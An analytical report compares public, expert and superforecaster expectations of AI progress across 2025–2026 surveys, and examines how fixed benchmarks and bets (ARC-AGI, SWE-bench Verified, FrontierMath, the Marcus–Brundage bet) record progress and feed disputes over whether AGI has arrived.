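In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP, the monthly forecasting panel, when an AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours. The median answer was 2037 among members of the public, 2030 among experts and 2028 among superforecasters.

The groups' forecasts for the near future were much closer. The best model could then complete tasks of 1.5 hours at that success rate, and the public expected 3 hours by the end of the year, only slightly less than the other groups did. The table extends each group's year-end forecast in two ways: along a straight line and at a constant doubling time.

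| Group | Forecast for end of 2026 | Eight hours, straight line | Eight hours, constant doubling | Group's own median date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 3 hours | 2029 | 2027 | 2037 |
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 | 2027 | 2028 |

Exponential growth bias can't explain the public's answer, because even a straight line through the public's near-term forecast reaches eight hours in 2029. Perhaps people expected progress to slow sharply, but more likely, many didn't connect the two questions. A forecast for December can start from the latest measured value, but few people outside the field have any basis for guessing when AI will manage a full day of programming. The medians also come from separate questions, so the typical person may not hold both views.

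The public gave lower forecasts on most of LEAP's other questions too. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly collection of data on AI from Stanford University, compares 68 of the panel's forecasts. On questions about capabilities, the public agreed with the experts only 9% of the time, and when they differed, the public expected slower progress in 71% of cases. For 2030, the experts' median forecast of accuracy on the FrontierMath benchmark was 25 points higher. Experts also expected generative AI to assist with about 18% of US work hours by then, compared with the public's 10%. (The report's list of highlights says 80%, but its own text and charts contradict that.)

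In one exception, the public gave AI a higher chance than the experts did of solving a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. If the solution that OpenAI announced in September 2026 holds up, the public will have made the better forecast. But people who know little about a problem may underestimate how hard it is, so one success doesn't show that the public judged AI's mathematical ability better than the experts did.

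### How views moved in nine months

LEAP has also asked one question twice, in the summer of 2025 and again in spring 2026. Panelists had to say how important AI will be by 2040 on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Credit cards are at level 7, a "technology of the decade". Electricity is at level 8 (the century), agriculture at level 9 (the millennium) and the rise of humans at level 10 (the epoch). Each panelist spread 100% of probability over the levels, and the average of the levels, weighted by those probabilities, is the person's expected level:

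$$E=\sum_k k\,p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the probability a person gives to level $k$. Moving 10 percentage points of probability from level 7 to level 8 raises $E$ by 0.1.

| Group | Summer 2025 | Spring 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

These figures cover only people who answered both surveys, including 264 experts and superforecasters. In the first survey, superforecasters most often chose "technology of the decade" as the most likely outcome. In the second, they most often chose "technology of the century" (43%). The share of experts who chose "technology of the century" rose from 38% to 53%.

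Superforecasters may have moved most partly because they started below the experts and came to agree with them more. The gap between the two groups fell from 0.36 to 0.17. But the public started lowest and hardly moved, so its gap with the experts grew from 0.68 to 0.81. A low starting point therefore can't explain the difference by itself. Neither can being asked repeatedly about AI, because all three groups belong to the same panel.

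A more plausible explanation is that the groups took in different amounts of news. During those nine months, AI models made large gains on METR's time horizon and on difficult benchmarks. Experts follow such results for their work, and superforecasters study them to forecast well, but most of the public would have had to learn about the gains from general news or from the products they used. Superforecasters may also revise their estimates faster when new evidence arrives. The survey didn't measure what anyone had read or which models they had used, so this explanation is a guess.

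The question is also about AI's importance, so a person could accept that AI had become much better at programming and still doubt that this would change society as much as electricity did. Nobody knows yet which group is right. The public may have missed important evidence, or superforecasters may have overreacted to a year of strong progress.

Many participants changed their answers far more than the averages suggest. About 15% raised their expected level by more than one point, and 11% lowered it by as much. Some may have had good reasons for such a large change within nine months, but others probably had no firm view at the start. The institute's summary gives no margin of error for the public's +0.07, which is small enough that the true change could be zero.

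Expectations also changed little in a much larger survey. According to Stanford HAI, the polling company Ipsos asked people in many countries how likely AI was to replace their current job within five years. In both 2024 and 2025, 11% said "very likely". The share who thought AI was very likely to change how they do their job was 21% in 2024 and 22% in 2025.

### Anthropic's survey of the public and its staff

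Sacher, Cotter and colleagues (2026), in *The AI expectations gap*, compared what US adults and Anthropic employees expect from AI. The polling company Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults in August 2026 and weighted the answers to represent the country (NDTV, *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*). Anthropic polled 1,334 of its staff in the same month.

| Question | US public | Anthropic staff |
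|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% of adults | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | Over half |
| Average share of own work that AI will be able to do by 2030 | 28% | 75% |
| A task that suits AI takes a quarter of the time or less with it | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |

Workers in this survey thought AI could do 28% of their work by 2030, while LEAP's public sample expected it to assist with only 10% of work hours. The difference is partly because the workers were asked what AI will be able to do, not what employers will use it for.

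The two groups agreed much more about the present. About a quarter of each thought a current system could plan, carry out and publish a scientific study as a qualified professional would, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. But nine in ten staff thought AI would be able to do research on its own by 2027, compared with 38% of the public. Depending on the task, between 19% and 40% of the public said AI would never be able to do it, compared with at most 2% of staff.

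TecnoAndroid argues that access to better models can't explain the gap, because that access should also have affected judgements of the present. The argument isn't conclusive. Anthropic's staff often try models before release, so they may see how quickly one improves on the last, even if they judge the current level much as others do. Members of the public could also reach a similar answer about the present by guessing.

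Occupation and experience explain part of the difference. Anthropic employs few mechanics or lorry drivers, and Americans in such jobs expect AI to take over the smallest share of their work. US workers in computing, engineering and science estimate that AI could do 33% of their work by 2030, and those who regularly use AI estimate 40%. The national average is 28%, so even the 40% estimate closes only about a quarter of the gap with Anthropic's 75%.

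The remaining difference could reflect better information, shared beliefs or self-interest. Staff may be better informed because they have larger budgets for AI tools than most workers. But people who expect AI to advance quickly are more likely to want to work at Anthropic, and the staff sample doesn't represent AI experts in general. The company also sells AI, and its value depends on what people expect AI to become. Its shares began trading on 19 November, according to The Business Times' *The end might be nigh. Here, have some Anthropic shares* (2026), about five weeks after it published the survey. This is a reason not to treat the staff's answers as a neutral forecast, even if they answered honestly.

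Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, argues for taking them seriously. He says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI, so its experience may show what comes next (quoted in *Anthropic 内部调查*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家). Its staff have unusual first-hand knowledge. But an AI company can reorganise its work around its own product more easily than a hospital can, and METR's trials showed that experienced programmers can badly misjudge how much time AI saves them.

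A separate Anthropic survey shows how much the choice of respondents matters. More than a third of about 9,700 Claude users expected AI to be able to do most or nearly all of their work tasks within a year, according to The New Indian Express' *Over 35% of AI users expect the technology to handle most of their work within a year*. "Most" is a looser standard than 80%, but the deadline was much closer. Users who delegated more of their work to Claude also expected AI to take on more of it, perhaps because they had seen Claude succeed, or because people with high expectations delegate more.

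The public's view can also change quickly. When Morning Consult surveyed another 7,613 adults in September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, up from 39% in August. That is a larger change than chance would normally produce in samples of that size. OpenAI announced its mathematical result that month, which may have influenced people's answers, though nobody asked respondents why they answered as they did. A news event may affect answers about scientific discoveries more than months of benchmark gains affect answers about AI's importance by 2040.

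### A study in which the groups were closer

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, found much less difference between the public and specialists. They surveyed academic economists, employees of AI companies, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public. The median respondent in every group expected substantial advances in AI by 2030. Every group's median forecast for annual US economic growth was 2.5%, somewhat above the usual official and private forecasts of about 2%. People disagreed far more within groups than between them.

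Respondents estimated the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030, in scenarios much like LEAP's. In the moderate scenario, AI can do almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person five days. On average, economists put the probability of moderate or rapid progress at 61.4%.

Respondents then forecast the economy in each scenario, so the researchers could separate disagreement about AI's progress from disagreement about its effects. Suppose a person gives rapid progress the probability $q$ and expects growth of $g_R$ if it happens and $g_N$ if it doesn't. Their overall growth forecast should be

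$$G=q\,g_R+(1-q)\,g_N$$

Economists expected growth of 3.5% by 2050 if AI progressed rapidly. If growth would otherwise be 2.4%, a figure chosen for illustration, someone who raises the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 40% raises their overall growth forecast from about 2.5% to 2.8%. Someone who keeps the probability at 10% but expects rapid progress to bring 10% growth would forecast nearly 3.2%. People who expect even very capable AI to have limited economic effects can therefore disagree a lot about AI's progress without disagreeing much about economic growth.

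Karger and colleagues found that experts disagreed about the long-run economy mainly because they had different beliefs about the effects of highly capable AI, not about how soon it would arrive. This analysis covered only the experts, so it doesn't explain why members of the public disagree with them.

Sacher and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In both samples, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong. The two groups appeared to reason about jobs in a similar way but start from different beliefs about AI. IT之家 reports that most of the staff expected unemployment above 12% in 2030, while most US workers expected 8% or less. The rate at the time was 4.2%.

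The studies conflict partly because they explain different things. Karger and colleagues analysed why experts disagree with one another about the long-run economy, while Sacher and colleagues compared the public with employees of one AI company, mostly about 2030. The company's average employee could have unusually high expectations of AI even if economists disagree mostly about something else.

The growth figures also come from different methods. Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast growth directly, so respondents could allow for slow adoption, regulation and anything else they thought important. Sacher and colleagues put each person's answers about AI into the company's own economic model. This gave median growth in 2030 of 5.4% for US adults and 17.1% for staff, according to the Korean summary *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026). Members of the public who were asked directly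 said 2.5%, so much of the difference between the studies' figures may come from the model. Using the same model for everyone also left little room for disagreement about how the economy works. Even then, beliefs about how much time AI saves, which are different from beliefs about how fast AI will improve, contributed most to the gap between US adults and staff.

The scenarios may have brought the groups closer in another way. Everyone in Karger and colleagues' study read the same descriptions and divided their probabilities among three broad options. As in LEAP's version, the "slow" option also covered almost no progress. LEAP's question about eight-hour tasks let people name any year, so it could reveal much larger differences. Many people can probably agree that AI will advance considerably by 2030 without having a clear idea of what it will be able to do.

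### Whether people like AI

Many people expect powerful AI and dislike the prospect. The longest US series of surveys comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more excited or more concerned.

| Year | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
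| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Concern rose by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT made AI familiar, and has stayed about the same since. But AI improved far more between 2023 and 2026 than in the year concern jumped. Someone using this series to judge whether people had noticed that progress would conclude that almost nobody had.

Americans have noticed some improvement in AI. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share who think AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for giving financial advice and five for giving medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now think AI is about as good as people, not better. These shifts are small for three years of rapid progress.

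This didn't make them like AI more. The share who think it does more harm than good rose from 31% in 2025 to 39% in 2026, and among adults under 30 it rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026. 79% now expect AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next decade. Hope and fear can have the same cause, since a system able to cure diseases could probably also do many people's jobs. The Decoder reports that in Anthropic's late-2025 survey of 51,993 Americans, the most common hope, chosen by 48%, was that AI would cure diseases, while 64% worried about job losses.

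How much people use AI doesn't reliably predict their attitudes to it either. Heavy users worried less in Chapman University's survey of Americans' fears, according to Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026). They may have learned to trust AI, or people who already liked technology may have been more willing to use it. But Gottfried and colleagues found that adults under 30, who use AI more than older adults, were the most likely to expect it to harm society. Chatbot use among all adults rose from 33% in 2024 to 49% in 2026, but the country didn't become more enthusiastic about AI.

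Surveys of the same public can also produce very different results. In LEAP's public sample, 42% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years. When Gottfried and colleagues asked a similar question about society, 16% expected a positive effect. Their respondents could also answer "equally positive and negative" or "not sure", but among those who chose a side, only 29% were positive. People willing to answer questions about AI every month may be more interested in it, and more hopeful about it, than the average adult. LEAP's public forecasts might therefore overstate how much the wider public expects from AI.

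### Attitudes outside the United States

Americans are unusually pessimistic about AI. Across 30 countries, 59% of the 23,216 adults Ipsos surveyed in spring 2025 said that products using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, up from 55% the year before, according to Stanford HAI. But 52% said such products made them nervous, also slightly more than before.

In Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Singapore, more than 80% of people expected AI to change their daily lives profoundly within three to five years, and people in these countries were more excited than nervous. About two-thirds of people in the United States and Canada expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, while more than 60% in Nigeria, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, India and the United Arab Emirates expected it to create more. So people who expect AI to bring large changes may or may not welcome them.

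Familiarity with AI at work may be part of the reason. In 2025, the University of Melbourne and KPMG published a survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries. More than 80% of employees in India, China, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates said they regularly used AI at work, compared with about half in most North American and European countries. But the survey was online, and in some poorer countries it reached mainly younger, urban and better-educated people. The results, especially in Nigeria, may describe the people most likely to use AI rather than the whole workforce.

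Attitudes can also worsen quickly where people had been enthusiastic. Ipsos found that nervousness about AI rose most in India, by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by only two. Indians may have noticed that AI was becoming more capable, or they may have heard more about job losses and fraud. Asking people how nervous they are can't distinguish between these explanations. To learn whether people recognise AI's progress, pollsters would have to ask what they think AI can do now and compare the answers with what it can actually do.

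## How tests fixed in advance record progress

People who agree that AI is improving can still disagree about whether it has reached a particular point. A criterion written down in advance helps because people can record the date when a model first meets it, even if the gains leading up to it were small. The ECI measures how much models have improved, but no score on it marks when a model becomes good enough at a given task.

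A useful criterion specifies the task, the pass mark, the conditions, the judge and the deadline. If people leave any of these open, they have to decide it after seeing the result, when everyone knows which choice favours their side.

### A bet on image generation

In 2022, image generators often muddled requests that combined several things, such as an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick. In *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* (2025), the blogger Scott Alexander recounts betting in June 2022 that AI would master such requests within three years. The terms listed five prompts, and a model would produce ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each had at least one completely correct image. If the two sides disagreed, the writer Gwern would decide. The two sides also agreed that robots could stand in for humans, because some models would not generate images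 of people.

These terms turn gradual improvement into a fairly sharp event. If a model gets each image right with probability $q$, its chance of at least one success in ten attempts is

$$1-(1-q)^{10}$$

If the prompts are equally hard and the attempts are independent, a model that gets 1% of images right has less than a 1% chance of winning the bet. At 5% the chance is about 32%, and at 20%, with four images in five still wrong, it is about 99%.

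Alexander claimed victory after three months, using images from Google's Imagen. His readers objected, and Edwin Chen of Surge AI had his professional evaluators check the pictures. They rejected the claim, and Alexander agreed to wait. Surge AI's *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* later showed that those two newer models also fell short. In June 2025 ChatGPT's GPT-4o met the terms, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander had helped write the terms and still judged the first result too generously, which is a good reason to appoint a judge.

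Forecasters were also too optimistic. In Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022), 85 people collectively gave a 90% chance that a model would satisfy Chen in 2023, but no model did.

In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus grants that Alexander won on the specifics, but disputes that AI has mastered compositionality, the ability to build wholes correctly from their parts. Marcus can be right about this even though Alexander won, because five prompts with ten attempts each are a small sample of what people might ask for.

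### Three versions of ARC-AGI

ARC-AGI has recorded AI progress for longer than most benchmarks. François Chollet, an AI researcher, introduced it in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns new skills rather than how much it already knows. The test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. Chollet and colleagues at the ARC Prize Foundation have since replaced the test twice.

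| Version | Task | Early scores | Later scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Infer a rule from a few grids | About 20% (winner of the 2020 contest) | 97.5% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | Infer rules that take several steps | 24% (winner of the 2025 contest) | 90.4% (Claude Opus 5) |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | Learn an unfamiliar game without instructions | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6) | 62.7% or 99.9% (GPT-6 Astra) |

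The early scores for the first two versions come from contests with their own rules, so they aren't strictly comparable with the commercial models' later scores. When the second version came out, leading commercial models scored in single digits on it.

The foundation gave a reason for each change. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which introduced the newest version, explains that ARC-AGI-2 kept the grids but required deeper reasoning. A typical task took people about 300 seconds instead of 30. By the time the foundation replaced ARC-AGI-2, it also suspected that developers had, perhaps unintentionally, trained models on large numbers of similar puzzles. A model can invent such puzzles, solve them, check its answers automatically and learn from the successes, millions of times over. One sign of such training was that Google's Gemini 3, which received the grids as numbers, used the correct colour for each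 number although nobody had told it which colours the numbers stood for or mentioned ARC-AGI.

ARC-AGI-3 therefore uses games. Players get no rules and no goal, and have to discover both by acting.

The dates suggest that this was part of a planned series, though critics could call it moving the goalposts. The foundation previewed ARC-AGI-3 in July 2025, and *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) announced its release for early 2026. At that point nobody had claimed the contest's grand prize for scoring 85% on ARC-AGI-2. The foundation also said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a top score wouldn't prove AGI, so it was not adding a new requirement when it repeated this in September.

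The series still has a weakness as a record of progress, because readers can see how much models have gained only by looking at the whole series. Its stated purpose is to measure the "residual gap" between AI and human-level intelligence, so each version begins with tasks that current systems fail. Someone who read only the latest headline would have seen AI's score fall to below 1% in March 2026, even though models had improved on both older versions.

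Chollet proposed an end point for the series in December 2024, when he wrote that AGI will have arrived once people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for AI. This rule has no deadline, and failing to think of such a task might only mean that the designers had run out of ideas.

On the third version, scores rose from below 1% to 62.7% in about six months. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* lists scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5, 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July. The foundation had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need many more moves than a person, but this proved wrong in September, at least under one set of conditions.

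### Why the conditions matter

ARC-AGI-3 scores a player by how few actions it needs. If a person completes a level in $h$ actions and a model in $a$, the model's score for that level is

$$S=\left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

up to a cap. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person gets 25%, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more than early ones.

A model's score depends on which person it is compared with. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, $h$ was originally the action count of the second-best of ten people. The April version of the paper uses roughly the median person who finished the level. If the second-best person needs 10 actions and both the median person and the model need 14, the model would score 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one. The change made little difference in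 the spring, when every model scored below 1%, but it could matter a great deal for a model near the top of the scale.

The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games means only that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games.

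OpenAI complained mainly about the *harness*, the software that shows a model each position, stores its history and passes on its moves. The official harness threw away the model's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages when the history grew too long. With this harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages instead of deleting them, the model scored 38.3%.

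OpenAI has an interest in a higher score, but Chollet partly agreed with it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that he considers general settings fair if they are available to every customer, but considers software built for the benchmark unfair. The foundation's launch paper had ruled out all harnesses on the official leaderboard.

When GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September, ARC Prize tested it in two setups. The Standard harness let Astra carry forward only the notes it wrote, while the Provider Adapter preserved its hidden reasoning and condensed long histories. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports the results.

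| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Both columns show the same model. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000. The launch paper had defined beating the benchmark as matching human efficiency on games the system has never seen. Astra met that standard with the adapter and maximum effort, using fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, but missed it on the same day under the other set of conditions.

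The standard harness is better for comparing models because it gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The adapter is closer to what customers use, and it lets a model remember its earlier reasoning, as a human player does. Scores from the two shouldn't be compared with each other, but TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% from the adapter with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% from the standard harness. On the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an eightfold rise.

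### What a high or flat score can mean

When a benchmark is saturated, or its best score stops rising, three explanations are common. The models may have mastered the tasks, they may have seen the answers in training, or the test may be faulty. More than one of these can apply to the same benchmark.

SWE-bench Verified contains 500 real bugs from open-source programs, and a model solves one if its repair passes hidden tests. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which could have looked like a slowdown in AI progress on programming. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its o3 model hadn't solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them.

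Many of the hidden tests required details that the problem description never mentioned. In one case, a correct repair failed unless it created a function with a particular name. Other tests checked for features that the description left out.

About 82 problems, or 16% of the full set, are faulty. If no correct repair could pass them, a model that didn't already know the answers couldn't score above about 84%. The best score was already close to that ceiling, so it would have levelled off even if models had kept improving.

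A model can pass a faulty problem if it has seen the official answer. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in one it recalled an unstated requirement from the software's release notes. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. All of them could reproduce the official fix or the exact problem text for some tasks, and Gemini 3 Flash could do so when given only a task's identification code.

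The faulty tests lowered scores and the exposure raised them, so nobody can tell from a score alone which effect was larger. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the benchmark "Flawed". OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

Hard benchmarks are especially prone to errors in their official answers because their designers often keep only questions that current models fail. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and that models correctly answer 70% of the sound questions and never match the wrong official answers. Among the questions that models fail, about 15% will then have a wrong official answer, three times the original share. Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions released in 2025, used this kind of filter. Later that year the research organisation FutureHouse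 estimated that published research contradicted the official answers to about 29% of the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions.

FrontierMath also contained errors. Mathematicians wrote its problems for the benchmark, and a typical one takes a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced in May 2026 that a review using AI had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* reported errors in 42%. Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed broadly similar, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. The old version was therefore better at comparing models than at showing how close they were to mastery.

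Epoch corrected or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, the hardest part of FrontierMath. If a right answer to each of those 19 would have counted as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original version. On the corrected version, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98%.

That score probably reflects mastery, but OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems. The most direct check would be to compare Astra's results on those problems with its results on the ones OpenAI has never seen. Unsolved problems are another check, because a model can't have memorised an answer that nobody has found. AI's recent solutions to open problems therefore make it more plausible that models have mastered much of this kind of mathematics.

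Researchers can detect exposure more generally by writing new tasks of the same kind. A model that has mastered the skill should do about as well on them, while one that has memorised answers should do much worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* describes such a comparison. The ARC Prize team credited Opus 5's jump on ARC-AGI-3 to better reasoning. But on Witness, a private benchmark of similar puzzle games by Guanghan Ning, Opus 5 only tied with Anthropic's own Fable 5 and another company's Kimi K3. Its gain over Opus 4.8 was also far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3, and it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unfamiliar way.

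Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of the same type, though his test can't show what data Anthropic used. Such training would be partly learning and partly leakage. A model that practises thousands of puzzle games does get better at them, but its score is then weaker evidence of how it would handle something new, which is what ARC-AGI-3 is meant to measure.

### Bets and questions about broader ability

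The economist Bryan Caplan gave ChatGPT one of his own midterm exams in January 2023, and it earned a D. He bet that no AI would earn As on five of six of his exams by January 2029. About two months after the first test, GPT-4 got an A on the same exam. Some readers suspected that it had learned from his published discussion of the first attempt, so he gave it a new exam, and it got another A. The two As weren't enough to decide the bet, but they showed that the D was a poor guide to how AI would do over the next few years.

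Broader criteria are harder to write. On Metaculus, forecasters predict when someone will announce the first "weakly general AI", which must be a single system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver medal of the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest
- score at least 90% on a set of questions that require common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to
- reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, a US college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data
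- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The system must also be able to do things such as explain its answers, to prevent someone from joining four separate programs together.

These terms are precise, but some are out of date. The Loebner Prize was last held in 2019. The limit on SAT papers made sense when researchers chose a system's training data by hand. Companies now train models on much of the public internet, which contains many SAT questions, so a frontier model might do all four tasks and still exceed that limit. Nobody has a strong commercial reason to train a special model to settle the question.

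In December 2024, Marcus agreed on a different set of ten tasks with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had left OpenAI. Brundage bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of them by the end of 2027. If he loses, he gives $20,000 to a charity Marcus chooses, and if he wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses. The tasks include following the plot of a new film, writing legal briefs without invented cases, producing over 10,000 lines of bug-free code and making Nobel-calibre discoveries.

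The bet gives its judges wide discretion, and they may take months and consult anyone they like. This avoids outdated conditions, but leaves more room for argument about which screenplays are "Oscar-calibre". The two sides later amended the terms, so that a system must now convert proofs from 20 mathematics papers into a form that a computer can check, and get all 20 right. The amendment limits how many extra pages the system may need to read in other papers, but gives the limit only as "TBA".

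Marcus and Brundage describe four of the tasks as ones that ordinary adults can do, two as requiring experts, and four as being at the limit of what the most proficient humans can do. An AI that did all the ordinary-adult and expert tasks but none of the others would score six, and Brundage would lose the bet. Both men agreed that a score of eight would be strong evidence of general intelligence, but they didn't say that a lower score would rule it out.

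### Measurable definitions of AGI

In 2023 a Google DeepMind team proposed replacing the yes-or-no question of whether a system is AGI with a scale. The scale rates how well a system performs separately from how wide a range of tasks it can do. An "emerging" AGI does as well as an unskilled person, or slightly better, on a wide range of tasks. A "competent" one does at least as well as the median skilled adult on most of them. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems must reach the 90th and 99th percentiles of skilled adults, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The team rated ChatGPT as emerging. Because they didn't supply a standard test for each level, people can still disagree about which level a model has reached.

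Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and colleagues proposed a more specific measure in 2025. They define AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in versatility and proficiency. The measure covers ten abilities from psychological research, including knowledge, mathematics, reasoning, memory, vision and speed. Each contributes up to 10 points:

$$\text{AGI score}=\sum_{i=1}^{10}s_i,\qquad 0\le s_i\le 10$$

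GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 about 57%, but GPT-5 scored zero for storing new long-term memories. A total can hide such a gap, because a system with nine perfect abilities and no lasting memory would score 90%, yet couldn't learn a job over several months as a new employee does. Weighting the abilities equally is also a choice, and someone who considers memory more important than speed would rank some systems differently.

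DeepMind has since proposed its own list of ten mental faculties and offered $200,000 in a contest to design tests for them, according to a news summary by AllMind.

### The 2026 dispute over whether AGI has arrived

At Astra's launch, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Siegler thinks "AGI" has become a marketing term. The term once had contractual consequences in OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft, but Brockman said it no longer does.

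Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared that AGI had arrived. He had also declared it in March, when he defined AGI as the ability to create a billion-dollar company. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, pointed out then that nobody agrees on what the term means. Huang didn't mention his March definition in September, according to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, so both men gain if people believe the claim.

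Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, makes a stronger argument. He and the computer scientist Peter Norvig wrote in 2023 that language models were already AGI because they could do things nobody had trained them to do. In Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent*, Agüera y Arcas separates generality from skill. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but not very capable, which is close to DeepMind's "emerging" level. Agüera y Arcas also works for a company that sells AI, but he made the argument about much weaker models, so it doesn't rely on Astra's test scores.

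The answer for Astra depends on the standard:

| Standard for AGI | How Astra compares |
|---|---|
| Handles an open-ended range of tasks (Agüera y Arcas) | He thinks models met this by 2023 |
| Can create a billion-dollar company (Huang, March 2026) | Nobody has shown it doing so |
| Learns any human skill as efficiently as people do (ARC Prize) | Matches people in ARC-AGI-3's games with the adapter; unproven elsewhere |
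| Outperforms people at most economically valuable work (OpenAI) | OpenAI reported no result on GDPval, its test of professional work |
| Can do eight of ten listed tasks (Marcus and Brundage's bet) | Marcus thinks it can do one or two |

In late October 2026, the news site EconoTimes pointed out that the GDPval result was missing. Marcus's estimate comes from Diario TI's *Jensen Huang afirma que Astra de OpenAI marca la llegada*, and it isn't a ruling, because the bet requires judges. Even a newer Astra fell short in Epoch AI's trial on its own staff's tasks, which is also relevant to OpenAI's standard.

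Other sceptics point to abilities that most benchmarks don't measure. Musser quotes Ben Goertzel, one of the researchers who popularised the term AGI, as finding that Astra does only what he could do himself, but faster. Goertzel says it lets him get more done, but he thinks it lacks a creative spark. Joscha Bach, another early AGI researcher, argues that a truly intelligent system wouldn't need to read the whole internet. His objection is about how a system acquires its abilities, so a model could do every human job and still fail his standard.

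The economist Basil Halperin told Roytburg that current models fall well short of a well-educated adult. He had asked GPT-5.6 to move his music playlists to another service, and it succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours. This example involves only one task and a model older than Astra, so it is weak evidence about Astra.

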